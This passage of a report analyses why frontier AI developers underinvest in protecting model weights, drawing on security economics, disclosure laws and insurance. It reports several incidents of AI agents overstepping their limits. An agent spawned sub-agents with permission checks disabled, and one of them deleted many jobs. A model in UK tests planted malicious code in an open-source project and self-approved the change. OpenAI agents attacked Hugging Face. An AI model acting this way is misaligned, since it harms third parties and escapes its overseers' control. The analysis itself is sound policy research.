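Anthropic also keeps its model weights on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are only as safe as the cloud providers that host them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't keep its promise to withstand corporate spies at those providers. The August report concedes that as Anthropic adds computing capacity, its weights spread across providers whose security varies.

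Some lapses look like ordinary security debt. For example, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered the problem through the deletion because its monitoring covered neither the employee nor the extra agents.

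The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They had access to Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. But relying on outside tips to find intruders leaves detection to luck. On the same platforms, a setting had disabled the filters on biological questions for eleven months, along with the record of what they would have caught, so the absence of alarms was not evidence that the models had been used safely.

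### Spies and job applicants

Frontier AI developers have started to spend on defences against state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter.

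Hiring former intelligence officers costs frontier AI developers little relative to their size, so it shows concern about security more than willingness to sacrifice for it. Restricting access to buildings is better evidence of that willingness, because it makes it harder for colleagues to talk to one another, and researchers notice the difficulty every day.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its staff. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who might later say they weren't warned. The passage is good evidence that Anthropic knows about the threat, but it doesn't commit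 the company to any particular spending.

### An empty record of thefts

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's weights. The nearest cases were leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an old Mistral model. In October 2026 intruders at Fireworks AI took incomplete weights belonging to a few of its customers.

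The lack of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that the weights are secure. If thieves had taken weights five times, and each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59% chance that none was publicly known. Developers also do not disclose some intrusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion the following year and reported that OpenAI had not disclosed it publicly because the hacker had taken no customer data.

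### Why a developer might spend more than a start-up

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI developers have more to lose. They put billions of dollars into developing their models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm with that much at stake has a far weaker case than a start-up does for spending nothing on security.

Frontier AI developers also lack two good excuses that start-ups have for delaying security work. A start-up may close before a postponed fix becomes necessary, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't count on that. They are less short of money than a start-up that must choose between securing its database and hiring a sales team. But they are short of computing capacity and experienced engineers, so security projects still compete with research for people, as they do in a small firm. The developers' own models give them an advantage here,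 because the models are among the best tools for finding flaws in the developers' code.

Government customers give developers another reason to spend on security. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. A defence ministry, unlike a consumer, can inspect a developer's security before signing a contract. Its inspectors will care most about the ministry's own data, however, and a developer that protects this data well could still leave its model weights poorly protected.

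Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A listing adds investors who can sell on bad news. At a hypothetical company worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $5 billion. Kamiya and colleagues found falls of about 1% after thefts of customers' financial information, but their study did not cover stolen designs, and a theft that stays secret can't affect the share price. Investors also press for growth, as Gordon told Congress, and a company that has just sold shares on the promise of growth will be under strong pressure to deliver it.

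### Why it might spend less

A developer whose model weights have been copied still has them and goes on serving every customer, whereas ransomware stops a company's sales until it pays or rebuilds. The developer's loss comes later, if a rival uses the copy to compete.

A foreign intelligence service also has good reason to keep a theft secret. Criminals reveal a theft when they demand money or sell data, but a government that uses a stolen model only internally may never do so. Even an insider's theft can take a long time to come to light. According to a 2024 American indictment, a Google engineer copied more than 500 confidential files on AI chips and data centres over about a year from May 2022, and Google found out in December 2023. Google discovered the 2010 intrusion from China only after the intruders had taken the source code. Investors, insurers and customers cannot respond to a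 theft that nobody detects, so a developer's executives may never face consequences for one that happens while they are in charge.

Models also lose value quickly. Suppose that sole possession of a new model is worth $2 billion to its developer at launch, and that this value halves every four months. A year later it is worth $250 million. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, an openly available Chinese model, is already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, sole possession of a leading model loses value even faster. But this decline only reduces the loss from a single theft. An intruder who stays in the network can take the next model too, and security measures built for one model mostly protect its successors.

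Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, better protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing staff access. Mehta adds that these steps could slow the development of new models. A developer racing its competitors notices such a delay immediately, and the delay may cost it much more than the equipment.

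Rivals will not necessarily follow a developer that improves its security. Suppose that five developers have equally good models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least one set is 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 36%, because the thief can try the other four. If all five do so, it falls to 10%. A developer that acts alone bears all the expense and delay of its security work for a small improvement in public safety. This is the best argument for Anthropic's preference for industry-wide rules. It does not justify doing nothing in the meantime, since the first developer's lower risk remains useful when the others catch up.

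Most important, the public would suffer the worst harm from a theft. A thief would get the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, have identical weights but different filters for blocking dangerous requests. rud.is describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute removed the usual safeguards from several models and deliberately gave them internet access. The models took action against real targets online in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change, though nobody had told it to attack that project. A thief who wanted such attacks could run many copies at once.

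Frontier developers might avoid paying for harm done with their stolen models, even though they could afford much of it, because victims would have trouble proving that a particular attack came from a particular stolen model. Shavell's judgment-proof firm, by contrast, lacks the money to compensate its victims.

### The thief's computing bill

Stolen model weights are useful only to someone who can run the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that developers were getting better results by having models do much more computation for each answer. If that trend dominates, he argued, securing the weights becomes less important, because a thief must still pay for the computation, which is the largest cost.

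Ord's argument is strongest for a thief who wants to sell the model's services. A rival that steals a model avoids the cost of training it, but still needs huge numbers of chips to serve millions of users, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. Someone who wants to find flaws in one country's power grid needs far fewer chips, because the model has to work on only one problem. The need for chips therefore reduces the developer's private loss from theft much more than the public's, which widens the gap between what each would want to spend on security.

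### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, it collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* also covers distillation as one of its seven areas.

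Under the August risk report, a distillation attack succeeds if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copying model measurably better at programming, hacking or biology. Anthropic's main defence is to hide the most instructive material. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites much of the main model's text between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training basic models on transcripts from its own service. They clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic applied the defences only to Fable 5 and described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

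Distillation lowers the return on guarding model weights, because a rival who can't steal the model can still learn much of what it does. According to rud.is, Anthropic also expects theft of the weights to become more attractive as developers close other routes by checking customers more carefully and limiting what transcripts reveal. Protecting the servers and protecting the product are therefore worth more together than separately, because a developer that does only one may lose its advantage through the other.

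Distillation requires a model's answers, so it works only on models that developers let outsiders use, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. Theft is therefore the main way to get an unreleased model that a company keeps for its own research.

### The gap between the firm and the public

The Gordon-Loeb model can combine these considerations, here with invented inputs. Suppose a developer that spends nothing extra on security has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen (v = 0.2), and each $100 million it spends adds one unit of protection (a = 1 per $100 million). A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the world $50 billion, including the developer's $2 billion.

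The best spending is z = (√(avL) − 1)/a, with amounts in units of $100 million. For the developer, avL is 1 × 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the best spending is $100 million. For everyone together, avL is 1 × 0.2 × 500 = 100, so the best spending is $900 million.

Raising a developer's security spending from $100 million to $900 million would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. The extra $800 million would prevent an expected $4 billion in losses, but only $160 million of that saving would go to the developer. Its shareholders would lose an expected $640 million to protect other people.

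The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the example | Best spending for the firm | Chance of theft at that spending | Best spending for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | 10% | $900m |
| Private loss of $8bn | $300m | 5% | $900m |
| Private loss of $0.5bn | Nothing | 20% | $900m |
| Total loss of $10bn | $100m | 10% | $347m |
| Total loss of $200bn | $100m | 10% | $1.9bn |
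| 5% chance of theft without spending | Nothing | 5% | $400m |
| 80% chance of theft without spending | $300m | 20% | $1.9bn |
| Protection costs four times as much | Nothing | 20% | $1.6bn |
| Protection costs a quarter as much | $75m | 5% | $475m |

The total loss from a theft is the largest uncertainty, and nobody knows how to estimate it, but it doesn't affect how much the developer spends on security. Warnings that a theft would be catastrophic will therefore not change that spending unless they also change how much the developer itself expects to lose.

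In the model, when protection costs four times as much, the firm stops spending on it, while the best amount for everyone rises from $900 million to $1.6 billion. Moving from defending against criminals to defending against states resembles this increase in cost. SL3 may pay for itself, so a developer has some reason to reach it without being asked. Each dollar buys less protection against a state, so the developer no longer gains from spending more, even though the public's interest in further protection is greatest there. If that is right, developers would tend to settle at about the level where the reported assessments put them. The same pattern would appear if SL4 were too difficult to reach quickly, so the ratings cannot confirm the model.

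If a rival in this example could get 60% of the value of a theft through distillation, by training on the model's answers, guarding the weights would protect only the remaining 40% of the developer's loss, or $0.8 billion. The developer's best spending would fall to $26 million. If the same proportion applies to the total loss, the best spending for everyone would fall to $532 million, which is twenty times the developer's figure instead of nine times.

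The economic model leaves out the cost of delay, which may matter more to these companies than the money they spend on security. By spending $100 million, the developer cuts its expected loss from $400 million to $200 million, a net gain of $100 million. If delaying its next AI model by a month would cost it $500 million, security work that caused a delay of more than six days would wipe out that gain. For society as a whole, spending $900 million yields a net gain of $8.1 billion, which would justify a 16-month delay at the same monthly cost. This comparison is rough because the public's losses from delay differ from the developer's. Users also lose when a useful model arrives late, but much of what the developer loses goes to its rivals, which is no loss to the public unless those rivals guard their weights less carefully.

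The Gordon-Loeb model does not suit catastrophes, and a public that fears a small chance of an enormous loss would want to spend more than the table shows. The table also treats the chance of theft as independent of other developers' security and assumes that every dollar helps a little, although the first dollars spent defending against a state may achieve nothing. The figures are unsuitable for setting a budget, but they show which inputs change how much the developer would choose to spend and which change only how much the public would want it to spend.

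### Neuberger's criticism and the replies

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She contrasted the labs' statements about the risks of AI with their spending on security. The press accounts give no figure for either company's security budget, so outsiders cannot quantify that contrast.

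In the model, a developer need not be hypocritical to believe that a theft would cost the world $50 billion and still spend $100 million on security, because $48 billion of the loss would fall on other people. The complaint has more force against a company that has promised to consider those people, such as Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. If Anthropic counted a tenth of the outside harm as its own, it would spend $269 million in the example, well above $100 million and well below $900 million.

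OpenAI told the Financial Times in November that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic pointed to its vetting of staff, access controls and monitoring for insider threats, and said in its August report that it has not yet met the bar but is investing heavily to do so. These replies show that the companies are working on the problem, but not that they are spending enough to stop a state. Anthropic's remark that no other developer meets the bar is probably true. That explains why a single firm hesitates, and it supports Neuberger's case for a requirement, because a rule that binds every developer would remove the fear of falling behind.

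Rosen wants the American government to share classified threat assessments and expert help with the companies. Such help could make each dollar spent on protection more effective, as in the last row of the table. The developer would then spend $75 million instead of $100 million, and its chance of losing the weights would fall from 10% to 5%.

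## What has made firms spend more: evidence from laws, liability and disclosure

Neuberger wants the law to demand more of AI developers. Governments have already tried to make other firms take more care with security, and researchers have compared firms or places before and after some of these policy changes. Few had access to firms' security budgets, so most measured something related, such as fraud, identity theft or the age of firms' software.

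### Who pays for card fraud

Anderson compared how American and British banks handled disputed card payments. An American bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally got away with replying that their systems were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

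Liability therefore seems to have improved care without raising spending, but the evidence is limited. Anderson and Moore give no figures, and they compare two countries rather than tracking either through a change in its law. The countries' banks, card systems and criminals may also have differed. The reasoning should still apply to a young firm with an open database, because the firm can secure the database and its customers can't. But a firm that could not pay for the harm has less reason to fear liability.

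### Telling the victims

In 2002 California became the first state to require firms to tell people when someone had accessed their personal data without authorisation, and by 2018 every American state had such a law. The timing of these laws was partly accidental. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". This helps researchers study the laws' effects, because the states that acted early were not simply those with the worst problem.

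These laws could reduce identity theft in two ways, only the second of which involves security investment by firms. People who receive a warning can freeze their credit or close an account, and firms may protect their data better to avoid having to send warnings.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare each state before and after its disclosure law took effect, allowing for national trends. Identity theft caused by breaches fell by an average of 6.1%.

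The estimate is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an earlier version of the paper, with data to 2007, found a fall of 2%, and HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes a draft that found no statistically significant effect. A later draft found a fall of 5.7%.

It is also unclear whether the 6% fall was in all identity theft or only in theft caused by breaches. The complaints do not separate thefts that began with a breach from those that began with a lost wallet, and in one survey 56% of victims did not know the cause. In the later draft, Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% fall both ways. If breaches cause 30% of all identity theft, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean that theft from breaches fell by about a fifth. Their data can't show whether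 firms or consumers were responsible for the fall.

The effect may not have lasted. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a significant decrease in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but none from 2005 to 2019. The laws did not change the number of breaches or records exposed either, and they were no more effective where victims could sue.

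The finding about breaches has a weakness that Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out years earlier. A notification law makes firms disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public hears of 50. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 but the public now hears of 65% of them, the recorded number rises to 52 even though the actual number has fallen. Other researchers compared firms that were subject to the laws with firms that were not, and did find fewer breaches afterwards among those that were. These firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weak IT controls.

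The laws also differ in ways that an average effect does not show. Some require firms to notify regulators or credit agencies, and some excuse firms from giving notice if they judge that a breach will do no harm. Kesari (2024) compared states that adopted a law with weighted combinations of similar states, and found that the effect on identity theft depended on the kind of law.

### Ten days newer

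Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, came closest to measuring security effort directly. Web servers usually send visitors' browsers the version number of the software they run, and the Internet Archive has saved these numbers for years. Murciano-Goroff used them to see how up to date 213,810 American companies kept their servers. Old versions have known flaws, and the firms that ran them were more likely to suffer a breach.

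After California passed its data breach disclosure law, firms headquartered there ran software 1.8% to 2.8% newer than they otherwise would have. In one estimate, the difference was 0.33 months, or about ten days. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, it was about a month. Murciano-Goroff called the effect modest.

The true effect could be larger, because California's law protects its residents wherever the firm is. An Oregon retailer with Californian customers had to obey it too, so the comparison group also had a reason to improve. Updating a web server is one of many precautions, and usually a cheap one. A firm might not have updated its server but spent heavily on restricting access to its database.

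Firms seem to respond more to a law that rewards a particular precaution. Many state laws excuse a firm from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, found that hospitals encrypted more in states with such an exemption, but that encryption did not reduce publicly reported data losses overall.

Firms can also prepare for a breach by holding more cash, which is a sensible reserve against legal bills but does not protect records. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies held more cash after their states passed notification laws, and that breached companies then cut investment.

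### Did customers punish Home Depot?

Supporters of these laws expect customers to leave firms that lose their data. In September 2014 the American retailer Home Depot disclosed that thieves had taken 56 million card numbers. They had used a supplier's login and gone unnoticed for months. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) uses one large bank's record of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores for the 20 weeks around the announcement.

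The breach affected every store, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with 114 stores farther away, because angry customers could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby. Sales and visits at the stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to the others.

The sales estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The count of visits is more informative and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But the design would miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally. The study also covers only one retailer, whereas Kamiya and colleagues found slower sales growth across many firms that had lost financial information.

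### Telling the investors

Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to tell investors about material security incidents, meaning those important enough to matter to an investor. A company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

The SEC's rule has sped up disclosure. In *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) found that companies became more likely to file the SEC's form and told the public about breaches far sooner after discovering them, though their first reports were shorter and less specific. Share prices responded more strongly to these filings than to other breach announcements, even after adjusting for the severity of the incidents. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports that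 the price falls were still minimal.

Companies also have some control over whether the duty to disclose applies, because they judge whether an incident is material. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed the mandatory form and 50 had filed a voluntary one, according to a law firm's count reported by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Counts of the mandatory filings differ. Most of the companies that filed voluntarily never went on to decide that the incident was material.

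The same rule makes companies describe each year how they manage security. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024. According to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*, the companies wrote new material instead of moving old warnings to a new heading, and investors hardly reacted.

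Investors seem to value evidence of security spending. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examines companies that disclosed security investments after the SEC sent them questions. Borrowing and raising money from shareholders both became cheaper for them. A company with little to show would probably have said less, so part of the gain may reflect which companies chose to answer in detail. Still, reported spending is harder to fake than a description of committees and procedures, which a careless firm can write as easily as a careful one.

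None of these studies measured whether the rule raised security spending, and the rule may change before anyone measures this. In January 2026, SEC chair Atkins opened a review of company disclosures (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* lists a suggestion to simplify the security descriptions so they avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Whoever made that suggestion evidently thinks disclosure can affect what companies do.

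### Twitter: fifteen years under an order

The FTC can't fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. It normally settles for an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC issued such an order in 2011 after hackers got into Twitter's internal systems. According to Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*, the order barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about security. It also required Twitter to run a security programme, with an independent audit every other year for ten years.

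In July 2020 teenagers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others by breaking into employees' accounts. Twitter then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security, and dismissed him in January 2022. Hendrix (2022), in *Transcript*, published Zatko's testimony to a Senate committee that September. Zatko said that Twitter was over a decade behind industry standards. He said that about half its staff were engineers, who by default had some access to live systems and users' data, and that it kept so few logs that thousands of failed attempts each week to reach internal systems went unnoticed.

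Zatko wrote in his disclosure that experienced colleagues said Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office. Twitter denied this, pointing to the outside audits it had filed with the FTC and saying that Zatko had taken no part in them, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*. Zatko had reason to be bitter because he had been fired, though he testified under oath. The audits don't settle the dispute, because Twitter could choose some of the auditors and, in Zatko's account, much of the checking consisted of asking the company whether it had improved.

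The penalty came in May 2022, before Zatko went public, and was for a different offence. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users. According to the FTC, this affected more than 140 million people. Twitter paid $150 million, or about $1 per person affected.

Zatko said that companies had "priced in" one-time fines, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose that in 2011 Twitter had known for certain that neglecting security would cost it $150 million eleven years later. At a discount rate of 10%, that bill was worth about $53 million in 2011, equivalent to paying about $8 million a year for eleven years. If a proper security programme cost more than that, the fine was cheaper. Zatko said executives did fear that a regulator would forbid them to make money from a type of data they had repeatedly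 mishandled, because rivals could go on using it. He also said Twitter feared the French data protection authority far more than the FTC. This is one former executive's account, but it fits the models, in which firms respond to expected losses.

The 2022 order banned Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively and required it to limit employees' access. X Corp. (2026), as Twitter is now called, petitioned in May to end the order, and the FTC (2026) invited public comment in June. X argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left and that the order imposes millions of dollars in needless costs. The digital rights group EFF replied that the order binds the company whoever runs it, and pointed to a large data breach at X in 2025. X's complaint about costs is some evidence that the order makes the company spend money, though X says the money goes on paperwork.

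### Do insurers improve security?

Insurers, like regulators, could push firms to improve their security by charging careless firms more. Anderson and Moore hoped that insurers would inspect their clients, advise them and gradually collect the data needed to price risk. But they noted that a flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of clients at once, and that insurers find such losses hard to cover.

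Insurance weakens security when the premium doesn't depend on how well the firm protects itself. The firm in the Gordon-Loeb example could lose $10 million, and its best choice was to spend $0.67 million on security, which left a 10% chance of a breach. If an insurer pays 80% of any loss and charges the same premium however much the firm spends on security, the firm has only $2 million at stake. Its best spending drops to $0.11 million, and the chance of a breach rises to 22%. If the premium instead falls by a dollar for every dollar of expected claims the firm prevents, its best spending returns to $0.67 million.

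Real premiums have often been closer to the flat kind, since Romanosky found that they depended mostly on a firm's size and industry. Researchers at RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve clients' security practices. By then, insurers had begun to tighten their terms as ransomware claims rose. They raised prices, and many refused to cover firms that did not require a second login check. This probably made some firms adopt the check, but it is hard to say how many, because firms were also reading about the attacks and might have adopted it anyway.

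### Certificates and contracts

A buyer who can't judge security can ask for a certificate, but a certificate helps only if careless sellers find it hard to get. Anderson and Moore warn that some schemes attract so many bad sellers that approved products are less secure than products picked at random. In the best-known example, which is about privacy, honest websites had little need for a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

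Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic controls, such as prompt updates and limits on administrator access. Since 2014 the government has required it for some contracts. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but the certificate may not explain all of the difference, because organisations that seek certification are likely to be more careful in other ways. A fair test would compare suppliers that got the certificate only because a contract required it with similar suppliers whose contracts did not require it.

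The US Defense Department began writing its own certification scheme into contracts in November 2025, too recently for a useful comparison. For a start-up, contract rules have an advantage over breach laws because they apply before anything has gone wrong and a founder can see how much revenue depends on meeting them.

### Two million planted prompts

Outsiders can sometimes test a supplier without its help. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI models through hosting firms and marketplaces, with a unique web link or login credential hidden in the prompts. Nobody else had seen these secrets, so if someone used one, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the results.

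Strangers used credentials that had passed through three hosting firms, where intruders had been copying customers' requests, in one case since mid-July. None of the firms knew until the researchers told them. At the firm with the largest breach, Dragos had planted about 200 Amazon cloud keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in October. The thief took every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen prompts had a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the host from storing them.

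Until then, customers could compare the hosts' prices but could not see the theft, so the hosts lost no sales over it. After the findings came out, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three of them. It also stopped listing 125 endpoints, the addresses at which models receive requests, as eligible for zero data retention. OpenRouter could act quickly because it already had other hosts to send the traffic to, which a hospital that had built its records around one supplier would not have had.

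In the earlier example, where customers could not see security, a careless firm kept $10 per customer and a careful one kept $5. If the careless firm loses that $10 when it fails an outside test, carelessness is more profitable only while the chance of failing is below one half. Outsiders can run a test like this without the firm's permission, and the firm can't choose a more lenient examiner.

There is no published figure for what the three hosts lost, and this is one episode rather than a controlled comparison. The method also catches only thieves who try the stolen secrets. Buyers can punish only a firm they can identify, and Dragos did not name the Chinese AI lab that opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection.

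### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone furthest in making manufacturers responsible for security. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers may not ship products with known exploitable flaws, must choose secure default settings, and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Windows 2000 Server, which installed its web server by default, would probably have broken the rule on default settings. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act mostly excludes software that firms run on their own servers for customers to use online, which is what many start-ups sell.

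The Act became law in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A revised directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 also lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software.

It is too early to measure what any of this has done to security spending. Reports of exploited flaws will rise at first because makers now have to file them, so the rise won't be evidence that products are getting worse. Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group, since most makers sell the same software everywhere. Some makers will have started spending in 2024 to be ready, so a study that measures from December 2027 would understate the effect.

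### How large the effects were

| Tool | Comparison | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for card fraud | American and British banks | Less fraud on smaller budgets, no figures | Two countries that may differ in other ways |
| Breach notification laws | States before and after, 2002–2009 | About 6% less identity theft from breaches | Consumers' caution may explain it, and Vaaler and Greenwood found no lasting effect |
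| Breach notification law | Californian firms and others | Web server software about 2% newer | Firms elsewhere had to comply too |
| SEC incident rule | Filings before and after | Faster disclosure | No measure of spending |
| FTC order | Twitter's conduct before and after 2011 | Disputed | One firm, no comparison |
| Certificates | Organisations with and without Cyber Essentials controls | 92% fewer insurance claims | Careful organisations choose to certify |
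| Outside testing | AI hosts before and after exposure | Three hosts lost OpenRouter's business | One episode, no sales figures |

The effects look smallest where the research design is best. Murciano-Goroff's study had a clear before and after, a comparison group and more than 200,000 firms, and it found a difference of days. The 92% figure comes from organisations that largely selected themselves. The best evidence is therefore on notification laws, and it shows a small effect.

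The effect of breach notification laws is small compared with the increase in spending that is best in the models. In the example where a breach did $30 million of harm to outsiders, the firm would have had to spend 150% more to reach the level that was best for everyone. Software that is 2% newer does not mean 2% more spending, but nothing in these studies suggests that having to notify victims produces most of that increase. Liability, bans on using data and the loss of a big customer cost a careless firm more, so they should have larger effects, but researchers have not yet measured those effects as carefully.

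## Measures proposed or adopted for frontier AI developers

Since 2025, governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed or adopted many measures that could change how much a frontier developer spends on security. These measures can raise the developer's share of the loss from a breach, make its security visible to outsiders, lower the cost of protection, or reduce what it loses to rivals while it improves its security. The invented developer from the Gordon-Loeb example is useful for testing each measure. A theft of its weights would cost it $2 billion and the world $50 billion, and it spends $100 million on security although $900 million would be best for everyone.

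### Making the developer pay

Suppose courts would make the developer pay for all $48 billion of harm to other people, but only if victims could prove that the harm came from its stolen model. The table shows how the developer's best level of security spending depends on the chance that victims can prove this.

| Chance that the developer has to pay | Best spending for the developer | Chance of theft at that spending |
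|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100m | 10% |
| 1% | $123m | 9.0% |
| 5% | $197m | 6.7% |
| 25% | $429m | 3.8% |
| 100% | $900m | 2% |

Even a 5% chance of paying damages nearly doubles the developer's security spending. Courts could in theory make up for thefts that stay secret by raising the damages for those that are proven. But if victims can prove only one theft in ten, the award would have to be $480 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Raising an award beyond what the developer can pay gives it no further incentive to invest in security. Heavy liability also gives a developer a reason to avoid searching its own logs closely and to keep quiet about what it finds, as Uber did.

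Existing penalties are far smaller. The main American law on the subject, California's SB 53, has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. Legislators cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If the developer in the example expected to pay $1 million after any theft, on top of its own $2 billion loss, it would raise its security spending by about $50,000. The actual effect is smaller still, because the penalty is for breaking the law's publishing and reporting rules, and a developer can have its weights stolen without breaking any of them.

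Selling to the military may further weaken AI companies' liability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal rules, argues that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if they should have foreseen the risk.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the Guardian and the BBC. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. Neither would compensate Hugging Face, but a win would show that a developer can owe money for harm to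 a company that never agreed to bear the risk.

California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If the case centres on that accusation, a penalty may again be a better measure of the cost of concealment than of the cost of weak safeguards. OpenAI has responded that the suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). A suit over stolen weights would also be hard to prove.

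### What the disclosure laws require

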